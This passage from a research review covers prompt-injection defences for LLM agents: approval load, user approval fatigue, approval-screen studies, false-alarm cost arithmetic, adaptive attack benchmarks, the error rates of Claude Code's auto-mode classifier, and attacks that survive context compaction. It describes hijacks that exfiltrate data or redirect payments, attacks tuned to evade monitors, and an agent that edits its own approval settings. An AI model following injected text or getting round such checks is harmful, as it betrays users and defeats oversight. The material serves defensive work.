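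Cai and colleagues don't explain how the system recognises that a task has ended. Granting new permissions also doesn't clear the context. If the user next asks the agent to send a file to an outside accountant, the agent gets new permissions while the stranger's request for the salary list may still be in its context, so it might attach the wrong file.

### Counting the approvals a secure agent needs

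When no automatic rule can decide, the software can ask a person, as RTBAS does if a call violates its policy. Asking too often would defeat the purpose of an agent, so Kolluri and colleagues measure how many questions a secure agent needs to ask.

Their *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of times a person has to step in, counted only over the tasks that the agent completes. A second measure sets a limit of k interventions per task:

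TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone. Earlier papers reported this figure for secure agents but compared it with undefended agents that could act without restriction. According to Kolluri and colleagues, that comparison exaggerates how much security reduces autonomy, since many products ask for approval before every consequential action.

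The Prudentia agent builds on FIDES and keeps its enforcement rules. FIDES doesn't tell its model what the policies are, so the model may open an untrusted variable unnecessarily and lose access to tools. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model has to write down why it needs the text and which calls will follow.

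Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a restricted tool, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. If the remaining steps need no restricted tools, the model can read the email without asking the user. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether private data should be released depends too much on the particular disclosure.

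The table shows their AgentDojo results, averaged over five runs. "Interventions" is the total for all completed tasks, and the other figures are percentages of tasks.

| Agent | o4-mini: interventions | o4-mini: completed without asking | GPT-5: interventions | GPT-5: completed without asking | GPT-5: completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.6 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 35.1 | 72.3 |
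| Asks only when labels violate a policy | 34.6 | 42.5 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 72.3 |
| FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2 | 41.3 | 57.1 | 78.9 |
| Prudentia | 19.2 | 59.4 | 7.3 | 72.7 | 80.0 |

With GPT-5, the agent that asked before every consequential call needed about three interventions for every four completed tasks, while Prudentia needed about one for every 11.

This depends on a model that can take the rules into account when planning. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 interventions to FIDES's 7.8 and completed fewer tasks without asking than FIDES did. On WASP, Prudentia needed no interventions and no attack succeeded, but the user's tasks were all posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text.

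The AgentDojo counts come from runs without an attack, in which the researchers assumed that the user would say yes. In runs with an attack, they assumed that a person would stop every harmful call. The second assumption matters more with endorsement, because one wrong answer can permit many calls. If the user endorsed the whole inbox, the stranger's message would count as trusted too, and the policy would no longer stop the salary list. To endorse only the safe messages, the user would have to read the inbox, which they had asked for a summary to avoid.

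### People get tired of approving

People probably won't catch every harmful call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often approval fails in general.

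Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When an agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action. Policies written by the participants blocked even less of this overreach than human approval of each action or review by a model.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A system that permanently restored the email tool after ten approvals might be relying on a user who had stopped reading the prompts. They also recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who refuses to let the agent email the salary list to the stranger probably doesn't want it to upload the list for him either.

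Software can reduce the number of questions by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but warns that it works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Sandboxing also doesn't help with the summary, because an email to Dana has to leave the sandbox.

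Other measures are meant to improve the approvals that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction to keep users engaged, monitoring for low-quality approvals, and changing people's roles so that they have no incentive to approve by default.

### What an approval screen must show

Even an attentive user can't make a good decision if important information is missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

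They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
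| The above, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen.

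The test conditions probably made people more careful than usual. They knew they were reviewing an agent, and half the requests were unsafe, whereas in ordinary use almost all would be harmless. Twelve decisions are also too few to show how people decide after hundreds. Yet even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, while Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop them all.

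Hossain and colleagues propose that an approval screen repeat the user's original rule word for word, show the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to the recorded events behind it. If the agent had copied salary figures into the summary, the screen would quote the user's request for a summary of the unread email. It would also show Dana's address, the full message, and a note that the message contains data from the salary list, which the agent opened after reading an email from an unknown sender. The user could open the record of each step. If the call changed after approval, the software would have to check it again.

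These statements have to come from a trusted record of tool calls, because a hijacked agent's own account could be false. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When software blocked everything the monitor flagged or couldn't verify, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A violation the monitor misses never appears on the reviewer's screen.

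## What does this cost in everyday use, and who uses it?

Most agent sessions involve no attack, so most of a defence's cost falls on users whom nobody is attacking.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, and hostile text tries to take over the agent in 10 of them. The company's monitor detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless sessions. That gives 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

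Tightening permissions on every alarm can still be worthwhile. Let p be the share of sessions under attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Let L be the loss that the restriction prevents in an attacked session, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. The restriction pays for itself if

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C

which means

L / C > (1 − p) × f / (p × d) = (0.9999 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 105

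The loss avoided must therefore be more than about 105 times the loss from a needless restriction. Detecting every attack would only lower this ratio to 100, but it would fall to about 10.5 if the false alarm rate were cut to 0.1% or if attacks were ten times as common.

Even a false alarm rate of 1% per session is hard to achieve. AgentSentry had the lowest rate of the four counterfactual defences that Zhang and colleagues compared, and it intervened in 4.1% of harmless tasks. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, that would mean about 410 needless interventions for each attack it detected, even if it detected every one.

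A taint trigger causes many more needless restrictions per attack. If half of the 100,000 sessions read untrusted data, including all 10 attacked ones, the trigger fires in about 5,000 harmless sessions for each attack. A restriction applied after every untrusted read must therefore cause the user almost no inconvenience, like the limit on email to Dana's address.

### Mild restrictions can be automatic

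Suppose the company can respond to an alarm in two ways. It can limit email to addresses the user has named, and approving another address takes the user 15 seconds. Or it can end the session, which loses 30 minutes of the user's work. These numbers are also invented.

| Response to an alarm | Time lost to 1,000 false alarms | Loss per attack that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit email to named addresses | 4 hours | 26 minutes |
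| End the session | 500 hours | 53 hours |

A leaked salary list might well cause a loss greater than 53 hours of work, so by this test ending the session could also be justified. But the company has to choose between the two responses. If the email limit already prevents 90% of the loss, ending the session can prevent only the remaining 10%. The extra 496 hours of lost work would be worthwhile only if each attack threatened a loss of more than about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work.

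The email limit can therefore be automatic, but ending a session needs stronger evidence, such as a second alarm of a different kind or a person's confirmation. The calculation assumes that the email limit stops most of the harm. It would be wrong for an agent that can also upload files, because the limit would not stop harmful uploads.

### What each check costs to run

A defence also takes time and computing power in every session, even when it raises no alarm. The table compares four types of check, using measurements from each system's developers or other researchers. The agents and hardware differed, so the figures show only rough differences in scale.

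| Type of check | What has to run | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label check | Ordinary code compares labels with a policy | No model call for the check itself |
| Classifier | A small model scores each tool result, or a probe reads the agent's hidden states | A hidden-state probe raised peak memory from 1.7 to 2.2 gigabytes |
| Judge model | A language model reads the task and the proposed call | AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check |
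| Re-run | The agent decides again with part of its context changed | AgentSentry raised model calls per harmless task from 4.5 to 8.0, and time from 17 to 38 seconds |

Comparing labels takes little compute, but the design around them may require more. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. FIDES also has to call its isolated model whenever a task depends on text that its planner isn't allowed to read.

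The total delay from slower checks depends on how many calls they cover. In a session with 20 tool calls, AgentWatcher would add 164 seconds if it checked every call, but only 25 seconds if it checked three risky ones. A fast first stage can reduce the delay in a similar way by passing only doubtful calls to a judge, as SIEVE's rules do.

### AgentDyn tests tasks that change along the way

The largest drawback of a defence can be that the agent completes fewer tasks. AgentDojo tends to understate this loss because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks from the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task forces the agent to change its plan, for example because a site emails a login code that the agent has to fetch from the inbox. Each task also includes at least one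 helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence can't do well by ignoring all outside instructions.

Li, Wen and colleagues use tasks that average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. They also put attacks only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a page's advertising banner. AgentDojo sometimes puts them in the main text of a trusted person's own website, where even a careful reader couldn't tell whether the owner had written them.

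The table shows results for GPT-4o in percent. Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters, ProtectAI is another text classifier, and Tool Filter removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
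| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No defence in the table both kept attacks rare and preserved most of the agent's utility. PIGuard and ProtectAI flagged helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 reduced utility only a little when there was no attack, but it discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, and the agent often needed the rest of that result. Tool Filter removed tools that the agent needed later. Progent can update its permissions during a task, but it had trouble setting them correctly with the larger sets of tools, and over a long task it eventually blocked almost everything useful.

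Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user rather than instructions in outside data, best balanced completing tasks with resisting attacks. It completed 55.0% of tasks without an attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. The original Llama model completed only 10.0% of tasks, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Security training alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain in task completion, so the original model may have had some other difficulty with the tool set-up.

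The attack rarely succeeded against newer models, even without a defence. Undefended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, it completed 28.3% of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that this widely used attack was in newer models' training data, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how much a user's answers would help.

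### AutoDojo adapts the attack to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of fixed attacks by generating new ones for each agent and defence. It starts with existing attacks, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes one new version in each of six rounds. The model's only feedback is the number of user tasks in which each version succeeded, and it isn't told which defence is running. It also can't tailor the text to a particular request, because the same text has to work on different users' tasks.

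The tests cover AgentDyn and AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, in percent. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adapted" is AutoDojo's. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injections from tool results.

| Defence | AgentDojo: utility without attack | AgentDojo: fixed attack success | AgentDojo: adapted attack success | AgentDyn: utility without attack | AgentDyn: adapted attack success |
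|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 46.7 | 59.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 19.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 41.7 | 36.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 43.3 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Defences that limit actions or check where arguments came from did much better. On AgentDyn, ROPE was the only defence in the table that made successful attacks rare while keeping utility nearly normal. ROPE and AutoDojo share several developers, including their first author, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

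A real attacker could succeed more often than the figures for adapted attacks show. Some adapted attacks did worse than the fixed one because AutoDojo has to report newly written text, even if an older attack worked better. A real attacker could use whichever works best. One of the four other adaptive attacks in the comparison also did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT.

Ma, Li and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. With PIGuard, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 54.2% when outside content determined the action itself. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was about 10% or lower in all three groups. However, only 24 cases left the action itself open, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacks succeeded against Progent in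 five of them.

A defence may add little to a model that already resists most attacks, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. These counts are calculated from the published percentages for 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 adapted attacks.

| Defence on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 7 |
| Progent | 36 | 2 |
| PIGuard | 27 | 3 |
| DRIFT | 26 | 6 |

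On balance, DRIFT prevented one successful attack and made the agent fail 14 more tasks, while Progent prevented five and made it fail four more. Because an always-on defence affects every session, its value also depends on how rare attacks are. If one session in 10,000 were attacked, Progent would be worth using on Haiku only if a successful attack were about 55,000 times as harmful as a failed task. On GPT-4o-mini, which is much easier to hijack, the figure is about 800.

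These ratios come from a few tasks and attacks, and a stronger attacker could change them a lot. They are still a reason to turn on high-overhead defences only for sessions where an attack could do serious harm, such as those that can make payments.

### What coding agents do today

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both combine broad permission rules with a model's assessment of individual actions, according to Ma, Hariri and colleagues. Anthropic describes two layers in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. A probe scans tool results, such as files and web pages, before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 assesses each action before it runs.

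When auto mode's probe detects an injection, it adds text to the context but doesn't remove any permissions. As Anthropic describes them, neither layer labels data and tracks it through the session. A warning is a sensible response to an unreliable alarm because a false warning does little harm, but a model can ignore it.

The classifier works in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The security blog mbgsec (2026) quotes Anthropic's error rates:

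| Test | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 samples of real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more harmful actions. That is a reasonable tradeoff if attacks are rare, though mbgsec points out that users get no new security guarantee. If the false alarm rate applies to single actions and errors are independent, a harmless session of 20 actions has about an 8% chance of at least one needless block. The slower stage runs only on flagged actions, which make up less than a tenth of ordinary traffic.

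Anthropic also hides the agent's own text from the classifier, so a hijacked agent can't argue for its action. AlignmentCheck keeps the agent's reasoning but leaves out tool results.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code tightens permissions by going back to asking the user to approve actions, according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. If the classifier misses 5.7% of attempts and a hijacked agent keeps trying to steal data, the chance that at least one of its first three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%.

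The user may be a weaker safeguard than the classifier. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans after a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. A user who has just seen three blocked actions would probably be more careful than those testers.

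A model can also give different answers to the same question. Ma, Hariri and colleagues gave a judge based on MiniMax-M2.7 the same 50 authorisation questions 20 times each. It gave the same answer all 20 times on only 32% of the questions. A user might therefore see an agent's action blocked one day and the same action allowed the next.

The paper's own system, MetaPermit, has a model answer five narrower questions about a call, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. This raised the share of fully consistent decisions to 42%. When MetaPermit refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged for the rest of the task. With Qwen3-235B, no attack succeeded in 7,545 cases, but utility under attack on AgentDyn's three environments fell from 45–69% to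 9–19%.

Unlike auto mode, FIDES relies on labels instead of detection. Costa and colleagues present it on Microsoft's research site as a planner tested on AgentDojo, with a public tutorial. They name no product that uses it.

### Default denial and automatic shutdown

In September 2026, a security executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and three AWS security specialists published guidance for companies that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that they consider default denial the most critical design pattern, in which software outside the model refuses every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. Under the guidance, high-impact actions always go to a person, while low-impact actions can run unattended if the system's confidence is high.

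AgentDyn shows how default denial can block tools that a task needs. Tool Filter also allows only listed tools, but it makes a new list from each user's request and often leaves out a tool the task needs. A company can instead write one broader list for each agent, based on the agent's job. This would block fewer legitimate calls but leave more tools available to an attacker.

The guidance also recommends that an agent see only records its user could open. That would not protect the salary list, because the user is allowed to open it. The guidance further recommends that no single component have sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. This would help more, because the email assistant has all three. Splitting it into one component that reads the inbox and another that sends the summary results in the dual-model pattern again.

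When something goes wrong, the guidance calls for containment on four layers at once:

- Revoke credentials and suspend sessions.
- Block outgoing network traffic.
- Disable tools and freeze the agent's state.
- Restrict access to data and increase logging.

Automatic *circuit breakers* suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The rationale is that an agent won't stop to reconsider when it sees a warning, as a person might. But in tests of hidden-state probes, a short piece of reasoning triggered by the probe prevented most or all of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A warning may therefore work well as a first response, but it can't guarantee that the agent will stop.

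A full shutdown is close to the most disruptive response possible, so its trigger has to be far more precise than the monitor in the illustration. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and the trigger detects 95% of attacks, needless shutdowns will outnumber justified ones unless the false alarm rate stays below about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

Checking that a trigger is this precise takes a lot of data. The guidance is for companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning detection rules. If a trigger raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is roughly 3/n. To show a rate below one in 10,500, a company would need about 31,600 harmless sessions without a false alarm, or more than 1,000 a day for 30 days. An agent that runs 50 sessions a day would take almost two years to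 reach that total.

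## Which injected behaviour goes undetected?

A trigger that raises no alarms in 31,600 harmless sessions could still miss most attacks, because harmless sessions can only show false alarms. An attack may go undetected because the harmful call looks just like the one the user wanted, or because the software has lost the record of where a text came from. The harm may also happen where the monitor can't observe it, or before the monitor raises an alarm. The attacker may also have written the text to get past a particular detector.

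### Harm inside the user's own task

Most test attacks try to give the agent a new task, such as sending the salary list to the stranger. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies *task tampering*, in which hostile text changes the outcome of the task the user set. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, it has used the right tool and paid the right buyer, and only the amount is wrong.

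Text like this doesn't need to contain a command, so they define injection by authority. Outside text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its author has no right to make. The buyer can describe the damage but can't set the refund. They count a lie about the damage as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

The email assistant has the same weakness. A supplier is in a position to say that they have sent an invoice, but not that the user's finance department has approved it. If the supplier claims approval anyway and the summary repeats the claim as fact, Dana may pay the invoice, even though the email went to the right person and the agent opened no private file.

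The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In every case, the user's request identifies the record or procedure that settles the decision. The harmful outcome stays the same within a case, while the hostile text targets different beliefs the agent holds about its goal, the rule that applies, the actions available, their consequences, the meaning of a displayed value, or the current facts. The benchmark includes 1,343 attacks that each target one belief and 90 that combine several.

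The table shows averages over five models, in percent. Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result. ARGUS allows a change only if the request, or content that it doesn't classify as anomalous, supports the change.

| Defence | All attacks: success | Attacks on the goal | False claims about current facts | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
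| Spotlighting | 15.6 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
| Sandwich | 10.4 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT, text removal only | 6.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| ARGUS | 9.8 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

DRIFT's text removal worked well against attacks on the agent's goal, but false claims about current facts succeeded five times as often. A false fact reads like ordinary data, so a filter that looks for conflicting instructions is likely to miss it. The models had a similar weakness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack on its goal, it recognised the manipulation 69% of the time, more often than for any other type of attack.

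Checking the tool call helped even less. In a closer look at two models, agents proposed 173 tampered calls under full DRIFT and Progent, and the defences blocked only 11, all through checks on arguments. Checks on which tool the agent used blocked none, because the user's task needed that tool.

CaMeL let through very few attacks but completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks, so part of its security probably comes from tasks it never finished. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and labels for this test themselves, and different policies might give a different balance between security and task completion.

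The benchmark makes detection easier by having the user always specify which source has authority over the decision, which people rarely do. A user who asks for a summary of the inbox doesn't explain who can approve invoices, so the agent or the defence would have to work it out. The benchmark also makes the attack easier, because the hostile text always reaches an agent whose task involves the targeted decision. A real attacker would have to guess what the user will ask.

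In reply, they propose that filters check whether whoever wrote a text has authority over the decision it could affect. Action checks could likewise accept each important argument only from a source with authority to set it, much as ROPE does for recipients and payees. That would protect the refund, which is one number in one field. But in 38 of the 90 cases the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email, where a false sentence can appear among true ones.

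### Manipulated judgement

Hostile text can also influence an agent's opinion without giving an order or supplying a false value. A paper's author could add praise for their own work to sway an agent that reviews papers, and a seller could plant product reviews to sway a shopping agent. Qu and colleagues call resistance to such influence *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If δ is an addition to the data that doesn't affect the correct answer, then the decision should stay the same:

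J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

For example, if an agent gives a paper six out of ten, inserting a sentence of self-praise shouldn't raise the score to eight.

None of the 11 defences compared with this standard guarantees it. Six, including CaMeL, DRIFT, Progent and Task Shield, offer no protection of this kind, and the other five offer some, mainly by removing text they recognise as an injection. These ratings are based on the published designs rather than experiments, but the reason behind them is convincing. CaMeL can stop a paper from choosing which tool the agent calls, because the agent can make that choice without reading the paper. But the agent has to read the paper to review it, so injected text can still influence the review. A label would correctly mark the finished review as untrusted, but the user would still want to see it.

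The property is also hard to test. Someone has to decide which additions are irrelevant, and praise from outside experts might be relevant if it were genuine. Models also vary between runs, so an agent that scores the same paper six one day and seven the next violates the equation with no attacker involved. A practical test would have to compare average scores over many runs.

Qu and colleagues offer no mechanism to enforce judgment integrity. Training models to resist injected instructions and cleaning the input both help, but neither guarantees an unbiased decision. The researchers argue that defining judgment integrity is still useful because tests that check only tool calls don't measure this kind of harm.

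### Stored text that outlives the check

A monitor can check one task correctly and still miss an attack that causes harm in a later task. NeuroTaint looks for such delayed flows, but only after the agent has finished. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that enforces labels across requests.

In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay. If an attacker has put a false account number or an instruction in the invoice, nothing harmful happens on Monday. SPA handles each request as follows:

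1. A model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can use only six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model process text, show something to the user, branch, or repeat.
2. Ordinary code works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if a tool call would break that tool's policy. A step inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition, so the check also covers implicit flows.
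3. Software runs the plan exactly as written. If a step fails, the request ends, and the planning model gets no second attempt. An attacker therefore can't use errors to influence a new plan.
4. SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. When the next request arrives, the planning model reads only the description, which it wrote itself before any tool ran. The value and its label return when a plan fetches them.

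On Tuesday, the planning model's input shows that an invoice is in storage but excludes any instructions inside it. The model plans a payment to the account on the invoice. The code rejects the plan because the account number still has its untrusted label from Monday. It also rejects the plan if the invoice is genuine.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model.

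| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner can read stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planner reads only descriptions | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner reads only descriptions | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Attacks rarely succeeded even without label checks, so the test shows much more about the drawbacks of those checks than about their benefits. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of delayed harm, because it mainly targets what the agent does straight after reading a tool result. Two of the attacks counted as successful against the full system look like scoring errors, since SPA had already rejected the plan in both.

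Hiding the contents of stored results did little damage by itself. When a task called for an earlier result and it was available, the full system fetched it 89.9% of the time. Most of the lost tasks failed because they involved passing outside data to a sensitive tool, as the invoice task does. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling each field separately, setting different requirements for each argument, and endorsing data after an explicit check.

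### When a summary replaces the conversation

Labels and approvals can also disappear within a single session. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, which is called *compaction*. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

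Compaction affects any defence that works out permissions from the user's latest message. After compaction, that message is a model's summary of the whole session, including emails from strangers, so the defence treats parts of those emails as the user's own words.

Fei and colleagues tested this with Progent. By default, it writes one policy at the start of a session, and a later summary can't affect that policy. But with a fixed policy, the agent completed only seven of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. They used the per-request version, so their results apply to systems that update permissions as the conversation continues.

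In one test, the user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, lists a different account. The session is then compacted into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies that either model wrote from the user's own messages never allowed it. In a further test of 80 runs with the policy based on the summary, the agent made the wrong payment 33 times.

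Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. In tests with two newer models, the summary marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 cases where it came from an injected instruction and survived into the summary. The same models rarely marked an account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that judges a record by text alone:

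P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged record) ≤ TV

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how different genuine and forged records are. It is 0 if nothing distinguishes them, in which case a system accepts both equally often, and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones.

Monitors that read the user's request have the same problem. Before compaction, AlignmentCheck allowed the attacker's transfer in two of 40 cases. After compaction replaced the request with a summary, it allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 cases where the summary kept the attacker's account number, and in eight of 162 where the summary left the number out.

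Fei and colleagues solve this by giving the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent continues from the summary, while the policy writer receives the user's original messages. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies these messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. A list without the user's latest message could bring back a permission that the user had just cancelled, so the policy writer receives either all of the messages or none. If it receives none, the agent gets no permissions.

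In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, seven of the attackers' actions succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. The agent completed nine tasks without the gate and 13 with it, or 19 when the software also presented the summary as a tool result. Without compaction, it completed 27.

Moving the summary to a tool result without adding the gate did almost as well in this test, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks. But it leaves the policy writer with only the user's latest message. In the rent example, that message doesn't include the landlord's account number, and the resulting policy allowed payment to anyone.

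The gate can't protect users who leave the decision to a document, for example when they ask the agent to pay whatever account a notice lists. The software would then have to authenticate the sender of the notice. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions, not inside a commercial product. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewer attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. In a test with altered summaries, the old version approved five of 33 harmful calls and the new version approved none.

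### Effects the monitor can't see

Rules about tool calls work best when each tool has one clear effect. A shell tool can run any command on the computer, so permission to use it covers reading a file, deleting a folder and contacting a server. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that coding agents can often run any command with any arguments.

A list of approved commands may not be enough to catch injected behaviour. In one of 11 case studies, a coding agent could run a simple network diagnostic without asking the user, and hostile text led it to send out private data with that command. The recommended fix is to limit the command's arguments to approved destinations. In another case, the agent could edit the settings file that determined which commands needed approval. The remedy is to keep security settings where the agent can't change them. Limits on files and network connections that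 the operating system enforces apply whichever command the agent chooses.

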